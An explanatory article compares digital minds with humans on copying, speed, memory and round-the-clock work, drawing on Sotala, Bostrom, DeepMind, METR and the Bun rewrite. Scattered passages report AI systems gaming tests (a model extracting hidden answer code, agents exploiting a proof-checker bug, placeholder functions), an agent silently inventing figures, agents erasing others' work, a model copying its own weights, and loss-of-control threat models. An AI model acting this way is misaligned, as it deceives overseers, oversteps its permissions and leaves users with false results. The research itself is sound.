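# The advantages of digital minds over humans, and the fears they raise

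## What is a digital mind, and what advantages are claimed for it?

A digital mind is a mind, or a system that does the work of one, that runs as software on a computer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are the most familiar examples. For decades, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that such a mind could have advantages over a human. It could work without sleep, think faster, connect directly to other machines, make copies of itself, and share what one copy learns with all the others. These advantages underlie the fears that AI systems will take over people's work and that they will take power from humanity altogether.

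### Uploads and AI systems

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, defined a digital mind as one that runs on a computer, and described two types. An upload would be a software copy of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person did. Nobody has made one, and Sotala cited an estimate that running one at human speed would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ calculations per second. An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system with abilities about as broad as a person's, and it need not resemble a brain. Its designers can use any method that works, so it could need far less computing power. One estimate in Sotala's survey is as low as 10¹¹ calculations per second.

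Whether a digital mind is an upload affects many of the claimed advantages. An upload would inherit boredom, fatigue and self-interest, and Sotala thought that uploads might co-operate no better than people do unless someone copied or altered them in suitable ways. Today's AI systems are not uploads, and they resemble people only because they learn from what people have written.

Some writers use "digital mind" only for computer systems that can have subjective experiences. Caviola and Saad (2025) used this definition in *Futures with Digital Minds*, excluding systems without that capacity whatever their other mental abilities. They asked 67 experts to forecast when digital minds would arrive, and the median respondent gave a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030. Whether AI systems feel anything matters a great deal for how people ought to treat them, but it matters little for a comparison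 of abilities, because a program that feels nothing can be copied as exactly and run as fast as one that has feelings. The broad sense of the term is more useful for that comparison, and it includes today's AI systems whether or not they have experiences.

### Models, weights and copies

A modern AI system is built around a model, a program that has learned from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The model consists of many simple calculating units in layers, and each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. Training runs enormous numbers of examples through the model and adjusts the weights slightly when the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.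 The weights hold what the model has learned, and in most current systems they stay fixed after training.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short units, often part of a word. It produces an answer one token at a time, and each token requires some calculation. Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, and it depends on the number and speed of the chips. Developers need compute to train a model and again whenever anyone uses it.

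A model's weights are stored in a file, which a company can load onto many machines. Each running copy has the same learned knowledge because it uses the same weights, but it handles its own conversation or task. A single model can therefore serve millions of people at once.

An agent is a model combined with software that lets it act. The software gives the model tools, such as a web browser, a store of notes or control of a computer, and runs it in a loop in which the model plans a step, takes it, receives the result and plans again. A person sets the goal but does not direct each step.

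### Three lists of advantages

Sotala defined an advantage as any factor that may lead digital minds to accumulate more optimisation power than humans. Optimisation power is a mind's general ability to achieve its goals, and it depends on allies and resources as well as intelligence. Many factors qualify as advantages, and Sotala sorted them into four groups.

The hardware advantages are faster thinking, more lines of thought at once and more memory. The self-improvement advantages are better algorithms, new mental modules (specialised parts of a mind, like the one humans may have for recognising faces) and the ability to edit one's own motivation. The co-operative advantages are copying, co-operation without self-interest, communication with fewer misunderstandings, and the transfer of skills. The last group is what Sotala called human handicaps, which are errors of human reasoning that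 a digital mind might escape. People answer an easier question in place of a hard one, picture every other mind as human, and drift towards beliefs that win allies.

Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages in his book *Superintelligence*, five in hardware and five in software. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage. Bostrom doesn't list human error separately, but he makes a related point about modules. People have dedicated mental machinery for seeing but none for engineering, programming or business strategy, so they must use clumsier general reasoning for those tasks.

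The newest list comes from Google DeepMind. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, published in June 2026 and revised in November) examines how AI might progress from AGI, defined as the level of the median human, to superintelligence, defined as exceeding what tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts could do on one problem in ten years. Its list has only six entries because it includes only properties that grow with more compute or better hardware in ways a biological brain cannot match.

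| Subject | Sotala, 2012 | Bostrom, 2014 | Genewein and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of thought | Serial and parallel processing power | Speed and number of components; speed of signals between them | Internal processing speed |
| Memory | Increased memory | Storage capacity | Working memory and memorisation |
| Taking in and sending out information | Faster communication between minds | More sensors, within a mixed entry | Input and output speed |
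| Copying | Copyability | Duplicability | Lossless replication |
| Moving between computers | Hardware upgrades, in passing | No entry | Substrate independence |
| Sharing what one has learned | Transfer of skills | Memory sharing | Sharing of learning experiences |
| Common goals | Perfect co-operation | Goal coordination | Outside the list |
| Changing one's own design | Algorithms, modules, motivation | Editability; new modules and algorithms | Outside the list |
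| Freedom from fatigue | Within motivation | Within reliability | No entry |
| Freedom from human bias | Human handicaps | No entry | No entry |

Substrate independence has its own entry for the first time in 2026. It means that an AI system could move from one computer to another, perhaps while running, or spread its parts over several kinds of machine. The older entries on replication and sharing have become more exact. Replication now includes a system's memory state, so a copy starts with the original's memories, and an operator can back up, halt and resume the system at will. Sharing now includes the raw corrections that training makes to the weights, which copies with the same design can exchange along with records of what happened to them.

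Human bias no longer appears in the list by Genewein and colleagues. They cover common goals and self-improvement later in the paper, where they discuss groups of agents and self-improving AI as possible routes to superintelligence and attach large uncertainties to both. None of the three lists has an entry for freedom from sleep, but Sotala touched on boredom and fatigue under motivation, and Bostrom mentioned tired brains in one sentence under reliability.

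The agreement among the lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sotala took part of the case for shared skills from an earlier paper by Bostrom, and neither had a general-purpose AI system to examine. They were reasoning about what should follow from a mind being software. By 2026, there were systems to check that reasoning against.

### What each advantage depends on

Some of these advantages come from being software. A program and its memory are a sequence of digits, so anyone who has the digits can copy them exactly, store them, stop the program, and restart it a year later on another machine. These advantages do not depend on intelligence, since a spreadsheet has them too. AI systems in 2026 have them in full. Companies routinely copy their models, but a model may not be able to copy itself to outside computers against its operator's wishes. The *International AI Safety Report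 2026*, which covers evidence published before December 2025, found that models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks that guard access to cloud computing. In at least one laboratory study, though, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers.

A digital mind's speed, memory and bandwidth (the amount of information that can pass in or out each second) depend on its chips, as does the number of copies that can run at once. Sotala's baseline is the smallest computer that would give a digital mind roughly the processing power and memory of a human brain, and any hardware beyond that is an advantage. In 2014 Bostrom judged that the brain still compared favourably with digital computers. AI systems have since gone far past people on some measures. Genewein and colleagues note that language models can take in several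 books within seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet. Such advantages can also arrive abruptly. If chips improve for years while the software for minds lags behind, there will already be much more hardware than the first working digital mind needs, so it could run very fast or in great numbers from the start.

The remaining claimed advantages depend on stronger assumptions. Sotala described a mind that reads its own design documents, finds and fixes an inefficiency, and so becomes better at finding the next one. This requires a mind that is easy to understand and modify. Sotala acknowledged that new modules, escape from bias, perfect co-operation, better communication and the transfer of skills also depend on this assumption, to differing degrees.

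Genewein and colleagues trace the advantages of digital intelligence to a single fact, that we know an AI's complete code. For trained models, this is enough to copy them but not to redesign them. No engineer wrote the patterns encoded in a model's weights, and knowing every weight does not tell anyone what the weights do together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as still poorly understood.

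Developers still change models by training them further and testing the result. AI systems already help to write research code, tune the settings of new models and design chips, which Genewein and colleagues count as a weak form of recursive improvement with people still involved. They describe three ways it could go further. AI systems could produce better code and designs for their successors, produce better data to train them, or work in groups that divide labour and spend the resources they save on more agents. The researchers leave open whether any of these would accelerate or soon stall. None of the three requires a mind that understands itself. Sotala also anticipated this, suggesting that a digital mind could try out changes on thousands of copies and delete the failures.

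Perfect co-operation seems a less certain advantage, because agents with a common task can still disagree over how to carry it out. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents pointed out the cheating to their peers, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott.

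AI models have not automatically been free of human bias either, since they learn from human writing and, in part, from human approval. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making them correct more often. Sotala had thought that a digital mind might escape the pull towards beliefs that please others, but training on approval can apparently reintroduce something like it.

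### When an advantage becomes a danger

A digital mind could have every advantage in the table without threatening anyone. For Sotala, the crucial risk was minds that have goals very different from humanity's and also end up with more optimisation power than humanity. The argument for worrying about goals is that human preferences are complex and poorly understood, so perhaps only a narrow range of goals would lead to a world people would accept if a powerful mind achieved them. The lists of advantages concern power, not goals. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate has taken place, restates Sotala's list as factors that might favour AIs if they ever came into conflict with humans, but these factors don't explain why a conflict would arise.

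According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems could escape human control only if they had sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. The propensity might come from flawed training or from a person who instructs the system to do harm. The opportunity depends largely on the people who deploy the system. A customer service chatbot and an agent with access to cloud computing may run on the same model at the same speed, but only the agent could set up new computing resources or send its weights elsewhere.

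That February report judged that current systems are not capable enough to cause a loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, repeats the judgement but adds that evidence of the relevant abilities is growing. Researchers now run experiments on autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown, which they previously discussed mostly through hypothetical scenarios. The Consensus also calls for continuous monitoring of systems with frontier hacking skills, citing Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as an example.

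The fear that digital minds will replace workers depends on much weaker assumptions. An employer only needs copies of a model to do the job better or more cheaply than staff, and even a perfectly obedient model could do that.

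## How much faster can a digital mind think and work?

Comparisons of brains and computers often start from two numbers in a Bostrom passage that AI Impacts reprints. Neurons, the signalling cells of the brain, fire at most about 200 times a second. A modern microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres per second at most, while light can carry them between computer chips at 300 million metres per second.

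A single thought takes a great many neuron firings or processor ticks, so comparing the speeds of these operations does not show that a digital mind could think ten million times as fast as a person, and Bostrom did not conclude that it could. He distinguished between serial speed, which is how fast a system gets through steps that must each wait for the result of the one before, and parallel speed, which is how many steps it can do at once. Because neurons are slow, anything a brain does in under a second can involve no more than about a hundred steps in sequence. The brain makes up for this with billions of neurons working at the same time. Bostrom expected that a mind that also had fast serial processing would do many tasks far more efficiently.

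### From operations to words

According to the article *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 has 1.6 trillion weights, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and writes 78.1 tokens per second. Each weight in use needs roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 100 billion operations. A processor doing one operation per tick, at 2 billion ticks a second, would need about 50 seconds to write a token. The model writes one every 13 milliseconds only because specialised chips do many operations in parallel. A neuron at its peak rate could fire two or three times in those 13 milliseconds, so the size of the calculation uses up the processor's whole ten-million-fold speed advantage over the neuron.

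A language model has to write its tokens in order, because each one depends on those before it. It can process the tokens of a finished text largely in parallel, so it reads far faster than it writes. Models reason by writing out intermediate steps, so writing speed is a better guide than reading speed to how fast they can reason.

Speeds differ a lot between models. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) ranked 87 models in June, drawing on measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Inception's Mercury 2 was fastest at 1,075 tokens per second. The next fastest reached 358, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 222. To compare these speeds with people's, a rule of thumb is that a token of English is about three-quarters of a word. Zimmer (2024) reported in the New York Times that 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study typed 51 words per minute on average. *The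 Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) takes 120 words per minute as the speed of an advanced typist and 160 as a comfortable speed for a spoken presentation.

| Writer or speaker | Words per minute | Multiple of speaking speed |
|---|---|---|
| Average typist | 51 | 0.3 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 0.75 |
| Person giving a presentation | 160 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | about 3,500 | about 22 |
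| Gemini 3.5 Flash | about 10,000 | about 60 |
| Mercury 2 | about 48,000 | about 300 |

The fastest models are generally not the strongest. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 highest for intelligence, at settings that make it reason at length. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, at low settings, had the shortest times per test task, at 0.6 and 1.1 minutes. The best answers usually require a longer chain of reasoning, so a model that writes quickly does not always finish quickly.

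### Do people think faster than they type?

If people think much faster than they can type or speak, the table understates their speed. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, found little sign of this. In the journal *Neuron*, they estimate the overall rate of human thought and action at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. Twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one thing from about a million, so a person who thinks of something in a few seconds during a game of Twenty Questions is working at 10 bits per second or less.

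Readers of English can often guess the next letter, so each character carries only about one bit of information on average. An advanced typist writes two words per second, at five characters per word, which gives 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second. Small differences in how hard the typist strikes a key are not counted, because they do not change the text. Random letters would carry more information per key, but expert typists type them much more slowly.

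To see whether finger speed was the limit, Zheng and Meister looked at blindfolded Rubik's Cube solving, in which people inspect the cube before they put on the blindfold. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in 65 bits. A record-holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, and took about as long to solve the cube. If hands were much slower than minds, the solving should have taken most of the time. In another contest, the champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards at about 18 bits per second.

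The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. Their list of measurements runs from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, with reading English at 28 to 45. Many of the entries also come from champions and experts. By the same arithmetic, the average typist in the Finnish study produced only about 4 bits per second. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain a visual signal was and how long people saw it. From the errors, they estimated a similarly low capacity for deliberate control of attention, 3 to 4 bits per second.

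The main criticism is that the estimate leaves out unconscious processing. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told Zimmer that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate, but he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks and memories. He and a colleague later published a reply titled "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second", which Cook (2026) cites in a review of how brains store memories, *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*. In an essay on the website of the brain-implant company Paradromics, *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle summarised the evidence as a limit of under 50 bits per second across many mental tasks.

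People could also have a faster stream of thought that never reaches the hands or voice. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* that existing estimates cannot rule this out, because they all come from people acting through their own bodies. Jiang still doubts that the stream would be orders of magnitude faster. A person solving a Rubik's cube makes a few decisions per second about which face to turn. The spinal cord, practised movements and the sense of touch handle the rest, so the conscious mind has little to send. If this is right, a brain implant would make people somewhat quicker but would not bring them near the speed of a computer.

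Leaving out balance and movement matters little for desk work, since measurements of a language model's speed leave out such signals too. At one bit per character, DeepSeek's model writes about 290 bits per second, nearly 30 times the rate of an advanced typist. Humans would have to process uncounted information very quickly to close that gap. But tokens per second do not measure how much useful thought each token contains. An expert may recognise a solution at once where a model writes pages of reasoning, so a fairer test is to time both on the same job.

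### Timing agents and people on the same work

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work*, compared human workers with AI agents on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The tasks included predicting stock prices, checking attendance records and designing a company's web page. They hired three qualified freelancers for each task, 48 in all, and recorded their screens, keystrokes and mouse movements. They gave the same tasks to four agent set-ups: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. A program checked the results of each task at several stages.

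On tasks that both human freelancers and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about eight and a half times as fast. The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. However, the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. One agent could not read scanned bills, so it invented plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Another could not extract numbers from the company reports a user had supplied, and searched the web for other copies instead.

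The comparison rightly covers only successful work, because an agent that gives up early looks fast. But this means the speed figure describes the jobs that suited agents best. Quick thinking explains only part of the agents' speed. They also wrote programs for nearly everything, including visual work such as slides, whereas people mostly clicked through applications such as Excel and PowerPoint. An agent needed about 34 actions per task on average and a person 981, although the recordings divided human work into smaller actions. A freelancer who wrote a script to clean a large spreadsheet would also save a great deal of time.

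In the same recordings, about a quarter of the freelancers' workflows involved AI tools. People who used AI for a particular step, such as collecting design ideas, worked 24.3% faster than those who worked without it. People who handed over the entire task worked 17.7% slower, because they spent their time checking and repairing what the AI produced. Wang and colleagues suggest that these people may also have been less skilled at the task to begin with, which could explain part of the slowdown.

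These agents date from 2025, and their successors are faster and more accurate. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and scored 72.6%. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. A system that writes thousands of words per minute can thus still spend most of an hour on one task. As an example of a larger project, Genewein and colleagues mention that Bun, a software project of about 500,000 lines, was translated from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Neither result includes a human time for the same work, so they show progress but not how much faster than humans the newer agents are.

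### Why the slowest step sets the limit

A standard formula from computing explains why a large advantage in thinking speed can produce a modest gain on a whole job. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967, and Sotala applied it to digital minds. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and a fraction f of it can go faster while the rest cannot. If that fraction runs n times as fast, it takes f/n. The other part still takes 1 − f. The new total is (1 − f) + f/n, and dividing the old time by the new one gives Amdahl's law:

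speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Amdahl had in mind a program running on n processors, but the same arithmetic applies to any kind of acceleration. Suppose a project needs 90 days of research and writing and 10 days of waiting for a supplier, so f is 0.9. If a digital mind does the research and writing ten times as fast, those 90 days become 9 and the project takes 19 days instead of 100, an overall speedup of about 5.3. If it does them a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days. Even if the research and writing were instant, the 10 days of waiting would remain, so the overall speedup can never exceed ten.

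| Share of the project that can go faster | That share runs 10 times as fast | That share runs 100 times as fast | No limit on its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Checking is often the slow part when AI does the work. Suppose a job takes a person 100 minutes and an agent 12, roughly the ratio that Wang and colleagues measured, and a person then reviews the agent's result for 20 minutes. The job now takes 32 minutes, so the gain falls from about eightfold to threefold. Halving the agent's time again would save only 6 more minutes. Shortening the review would save more, but it could let through errors like the invented amounts in the bills example. People can sometimes speed up the checking by changing the work. A software team, for example, can replace part of a human review with automatic tests, which are faster.

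Sotala cites John Gustafson's reply to Amdahl that, in practice, people use extra processors to tackle larger problems. The part that can run in parallel grows with the problem, while the serial part stays about constant. A consultant with a fixed deadline might still spend the same hour meeting the client, but could arrive having compared thousands of contracts instead of twenty. Sotala expected that a digital mind could similarly follow more lines of thought and take more into account before a decision, even where it could not decide any sooner.

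Small gains in speed also matter. Sotala calculated that a mind running 10% faster than another gains more than an extra month of thinking over a year, since a tenth of 365 days is about 36 days. If the two have equal skills and resources, the faster one should come out ahead. The agents in the 2025 comparison did not meet the condition of equal skill. But when competitors are otherwise matched, or a decision has to come within seconds, a lead of less than tenfold can be enough to win. A digital mind's ability to work around the clock would add to this advantage.

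### The speed explosion

Some writers have argued that digital minds could also make themselves faster at an accelerating rate. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out the idea in 1985. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) quotes a short version from 1996 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Suppose that computing speed doubles for every two years of work by computer designers, and that equally capable digital minds take over the design. Their speed doubles after the first two years, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one year, the following round in six months, and the one after that in three. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, approaches four years, so in theory speed becomes infinite by the end of the fourth year.

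Chalmers distinguished this speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a cleverer one. Either could happen without the other, because a mind that runs a thousand times as fast may still be unable to solve a problem that needs a better idea. Chalmers thought they would reinforce each other if both occurred. *Can Intelligence Explode* (Hutter, 2012) also treats them separately. The claim is only that thinking could reach speeds far beyond the human range within a few years, since physics would stop the process long before speed became infinite.

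The most obvious obstacle, which Sotala named, is the time needed to build the computers. Faster designers do not make a chip factory run faster. If a two-year round consists of 18 months of design and 6 months of manufacturing, and each doubling of speed halves only the design time, the rounds take 24 months, 15 months, 10.5 months and so on. They never fall below 6 months, a quarter of their original length, which is the limit Amdahl's law gives when three-quarters of the work can be sped up. After about four years, when speed becomes infinite in Yudkowsky's calculation, it has doubled only three times. It would eventually double every six months, which would still be extraordinary progress, but as steady growth rather than a runaway.

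Several other assumptions in the argument look doubtful. Yudkowsky later marked the 1996 article as obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends. Chalmers thought software was a bigger obstacle to AI than hardware. Genewein and colleagues call endless accelerating growth a strong assumption, because frictions in finite systems usually bend the curve into an S shape. They consider it unknown where growth would slow for AI research, which AI systems have only begun to automate.

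Digital researchers could speed themselves up without waiting for new factories by finding better algorithms, which can run on chips a company already owns. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, while better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year. Digital researchers would still have to test their ideas, and training experiments take time on the same chips, so the length of the experiments would matter as much as how fast they think.

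The argument also assumes that a better computer makes a mind faster. Sotala observed in 2012 that recent gains in computing power had come increasingly from doing more things in parallel. If a mind's work does not divide well into parallel tasks, such gains may not make it think much faster. Its operator could run more copies instead, but progress would then depend on how much of the research the copies could do in parallel.

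## What does a mind gain by never sleeping?

A digital mind, like any computer program, does not get tired. Given power and working hardware, it can work as well at four in the morning as at noon, and it needs no weekends or holidays. The size of this advantage depends on how much people lose to sleep and tiredness, and on how long a machine can keep working in practice.

### What tiredness costs people

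In 2003, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues studied sleep loss in 48 healthy adult volunteers, who either spent eight, six or four hours in bed each night for two weeks or went three nights without sleep. In the six-hour and four-hour groups, scores on tests of attention, memory and mental arithmetic got worse as the days went by. According to soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, the six-hour sleepers ended up with as many lapses of attention as people who had missed one night of sleep, and the four-hour sleepers had as many as people who had missed two. Most of them did not realise how badly they were doing. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose in the first days and then barely changed.

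In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), 66 volunteers spent three to nine hours in bed each night for a week. In the three-hour group, reactions slower than half a second became steadily more common. Such lapses matter because, as Lim and Dinges note in *Sleep Deprivation and Vigilant Attention*, many theorists regard steady attention as the foundation of more complex thinking.

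People who sleep enough lose little performance during a normal day. In *Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules*, a well-rested group performed about equally well throughout 16 hours awake. People who had been awake for 21 hours were less vigilant and processed information more slowly.

Monotonous work wears people down much sooner. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth simulated radar watching by asking volunteers to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

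Longer hours do not make up the difference either. In *The Productivity of Working Hours*, the economist John Pencavel (2014) analysed records of British munitions workers in the First World War and found that output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and a 70-hour week produced little more than a 56-hour week.

### How much round-the-clock work adds

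A week has 168 hours and a standard working week has 40, so a mind that never stops can work 4.2 times as many hours as a full-time employee. Hospitals, power stations and police control rooms need about five people per post to cover every hour of the week, rather than 4.2, because people take holidays and fall ill.

For an organisation that staffs a post around the clock, the main advantages of a sleepless worker are that it does the work of several paid employees and removes the handovers between them. With eight-hour shifts, a post changes hands 21 times a week, and each time some information is lost when the person leaving briefs the person arriving.

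Never sleeping helps more when the work is a single long chain of thought. A thousand people can split a thousand separate one-hour problems, but they would find it much harder to share a fault that reveals a new fault each time someone fixes it. If such a problem takes 1,000 hours of thought, one person working standard weeks needs 25 weeks, and an equally fast mind that never stops needs about six. Extra staff would help less with this work than on a hospital ward, since each newcomer would have to learn everything the last one had worked out.

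Never sleeping also helps with surveillance. A rota of five guards can keep someone watching the screens all night, but Mackworth's results suggest that each guard will miss more of what appears on them after half an hour. A program can apply the same test to the last hour of footage as to the first.

Never sleeping also helps in contests that run overnight. If a company's security staff leave at six in the evening and return at nine in the morning, an attacker has 15 hours before anyone looks at the alarms. Working nonstop also multiplies the gains from speed. At the eight-and-a-half-fold speed that Wang and colleagues measured, an agent working all 168 hours of a week would do about as much as one person does in 36 40-hour weeks.

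Few workplaces could get that much out of an agent that never sleeps. It would need 36 weeks' worth of tasks it can do well, and someone would have to check the results. If a manager who works from nine to six has to approve every result, an agent that finishes at seven in the evening waits 14 hours to start the next step.

### Eleven days on one project

The best-documented long project by AI agents in 2026 is the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), described how agents running on Anthropic's Claude rewrote it from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner works at Anthropic, which had bought Bun the previous December, and used a Claude model that was not yet on sale. The account therefore comes from an interested party, though users can test the resulting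 program themselves.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate patterns of Zig code into Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide for all the agents. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. In each group of four, one agent wrote the code, two looked for mistakes and one applied the corrections. At peak, 64 agents were running and together wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

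None of that code worked at first. After the agents separated some tangled parts of the program, the compiler (the tool that turns code into a runnable program) reported about 16,000 errors, and the agents worked through them one part at a time. Then they ran Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner accepted the new code when every test passed. Users later found 19 things the translation had broken, and the team fixed them all.

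Sumner supervised the agents for most of the 11 days, reading their output and rewriting their instructions when something went wrong. The project did continue through the night. In a log of saved changes, about a quarter came between midnight and 6 a.m., the share expected if work were spread evenly over the day. But about three-fifths of these overnight changes came on a single night, and there were also long quiet stretches.

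Writing on Bun's website, Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, or 33 times as long. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of 4.2, and using up to 64 agents instead of three engineers accounts for about 21. Together these would make the work about 90 times faster, so on this estimate each agent got less done per hour than an engineer would have. Half of the agents in each group were only reviewing, and probably fewer than 64 were busy most of the time. The number of copies accounts for most of the speedup, though working around the clock also helped.

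### What a time horizon measures

People often cite time horizons as evidence of how long AI agents can work on their own, but they measure something else. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds with a given probability. METR is a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

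log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log t

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the agent's results. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so log t = a/b. That value of t is the 50% time horizon.

An agent with a two-hour horizon therefore has about an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours, and it usually works several times faster than the person. At the ratio in Wang and colleagues' comparison, a task that takes a person 16 hours would take an agent about two. Never sleeping hardly matters within such a task, but it lets the agent start the next one straight away, all night.

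METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. The technology news site The Decoder pointed out that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test are that long, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Cheating makes the numbers even less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited flaws in the test instead of solving the task. In one case, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The model's horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, over 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours if those attempts are excluded. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

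The same proportional gain in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

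METR's newest results came out on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that progress is fast and increasingly hard to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. The models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

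Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that charts such as METR's greatly overstate what agents can do in ordinary work. Data from inside two AI companies suggest that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while METR's chart gives Mythos Preview 4 hours at the same success rate. Part of the gap arises because METR's testers are new to each task, while a company's own engineers already know the code and would finish sooner. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic checks, which everyday work often lacks.

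The Bun translation would have taken people years of labour, but it is consistent with these short horizons. METR would not count it as one task of that length, because much of it split into thousands of small pieces. The agents could also use Bun's test suite to check whether each piece worked. Agents would find it much harder to sustain a long project without those features, such as choosing a direction for research.

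### What interrupts a machine

A language model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. This window has to hold the agent's instructions, the files it has read and the record of what it has done. When it fills up, the software usually replaces older material with a summary, and details disappear. The agents that translated Bun took in 5.9 billion tokens of new text, enough to fill a window of a million tokens 5,900 times. They could still do the work because each agent handled a small piece and the decisions they all needed were in shared documents.

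Errors also build up. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is about 0.004%. If checks catch nine out of ten mistakes, the chances rise to about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. So how long an agent can usefully run depends heavily on how well its work is checked.

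Sumner's agents made several mistakes that could have ruined the project. Two minutes into the main translation, some of them began running commands that set aside or erased other agents' unsaved work, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, when told to make the code compile, agents replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. A person might have made the first mistake only once, but when dozens of agents follow the same instructions, a bad habit spreads quickly until someone changes the instructions.

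Machines break down too. The computer running the Bun tests ran out of disk space and crashed several times, and once a single slow search froze it for minutes. A supplier can also withdraw the model. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the model used for the translation later became unavailable because of US export controls. An outage at one AI company can stop every copy of its model at once, whereas employees rarely all fall ill on the same day.

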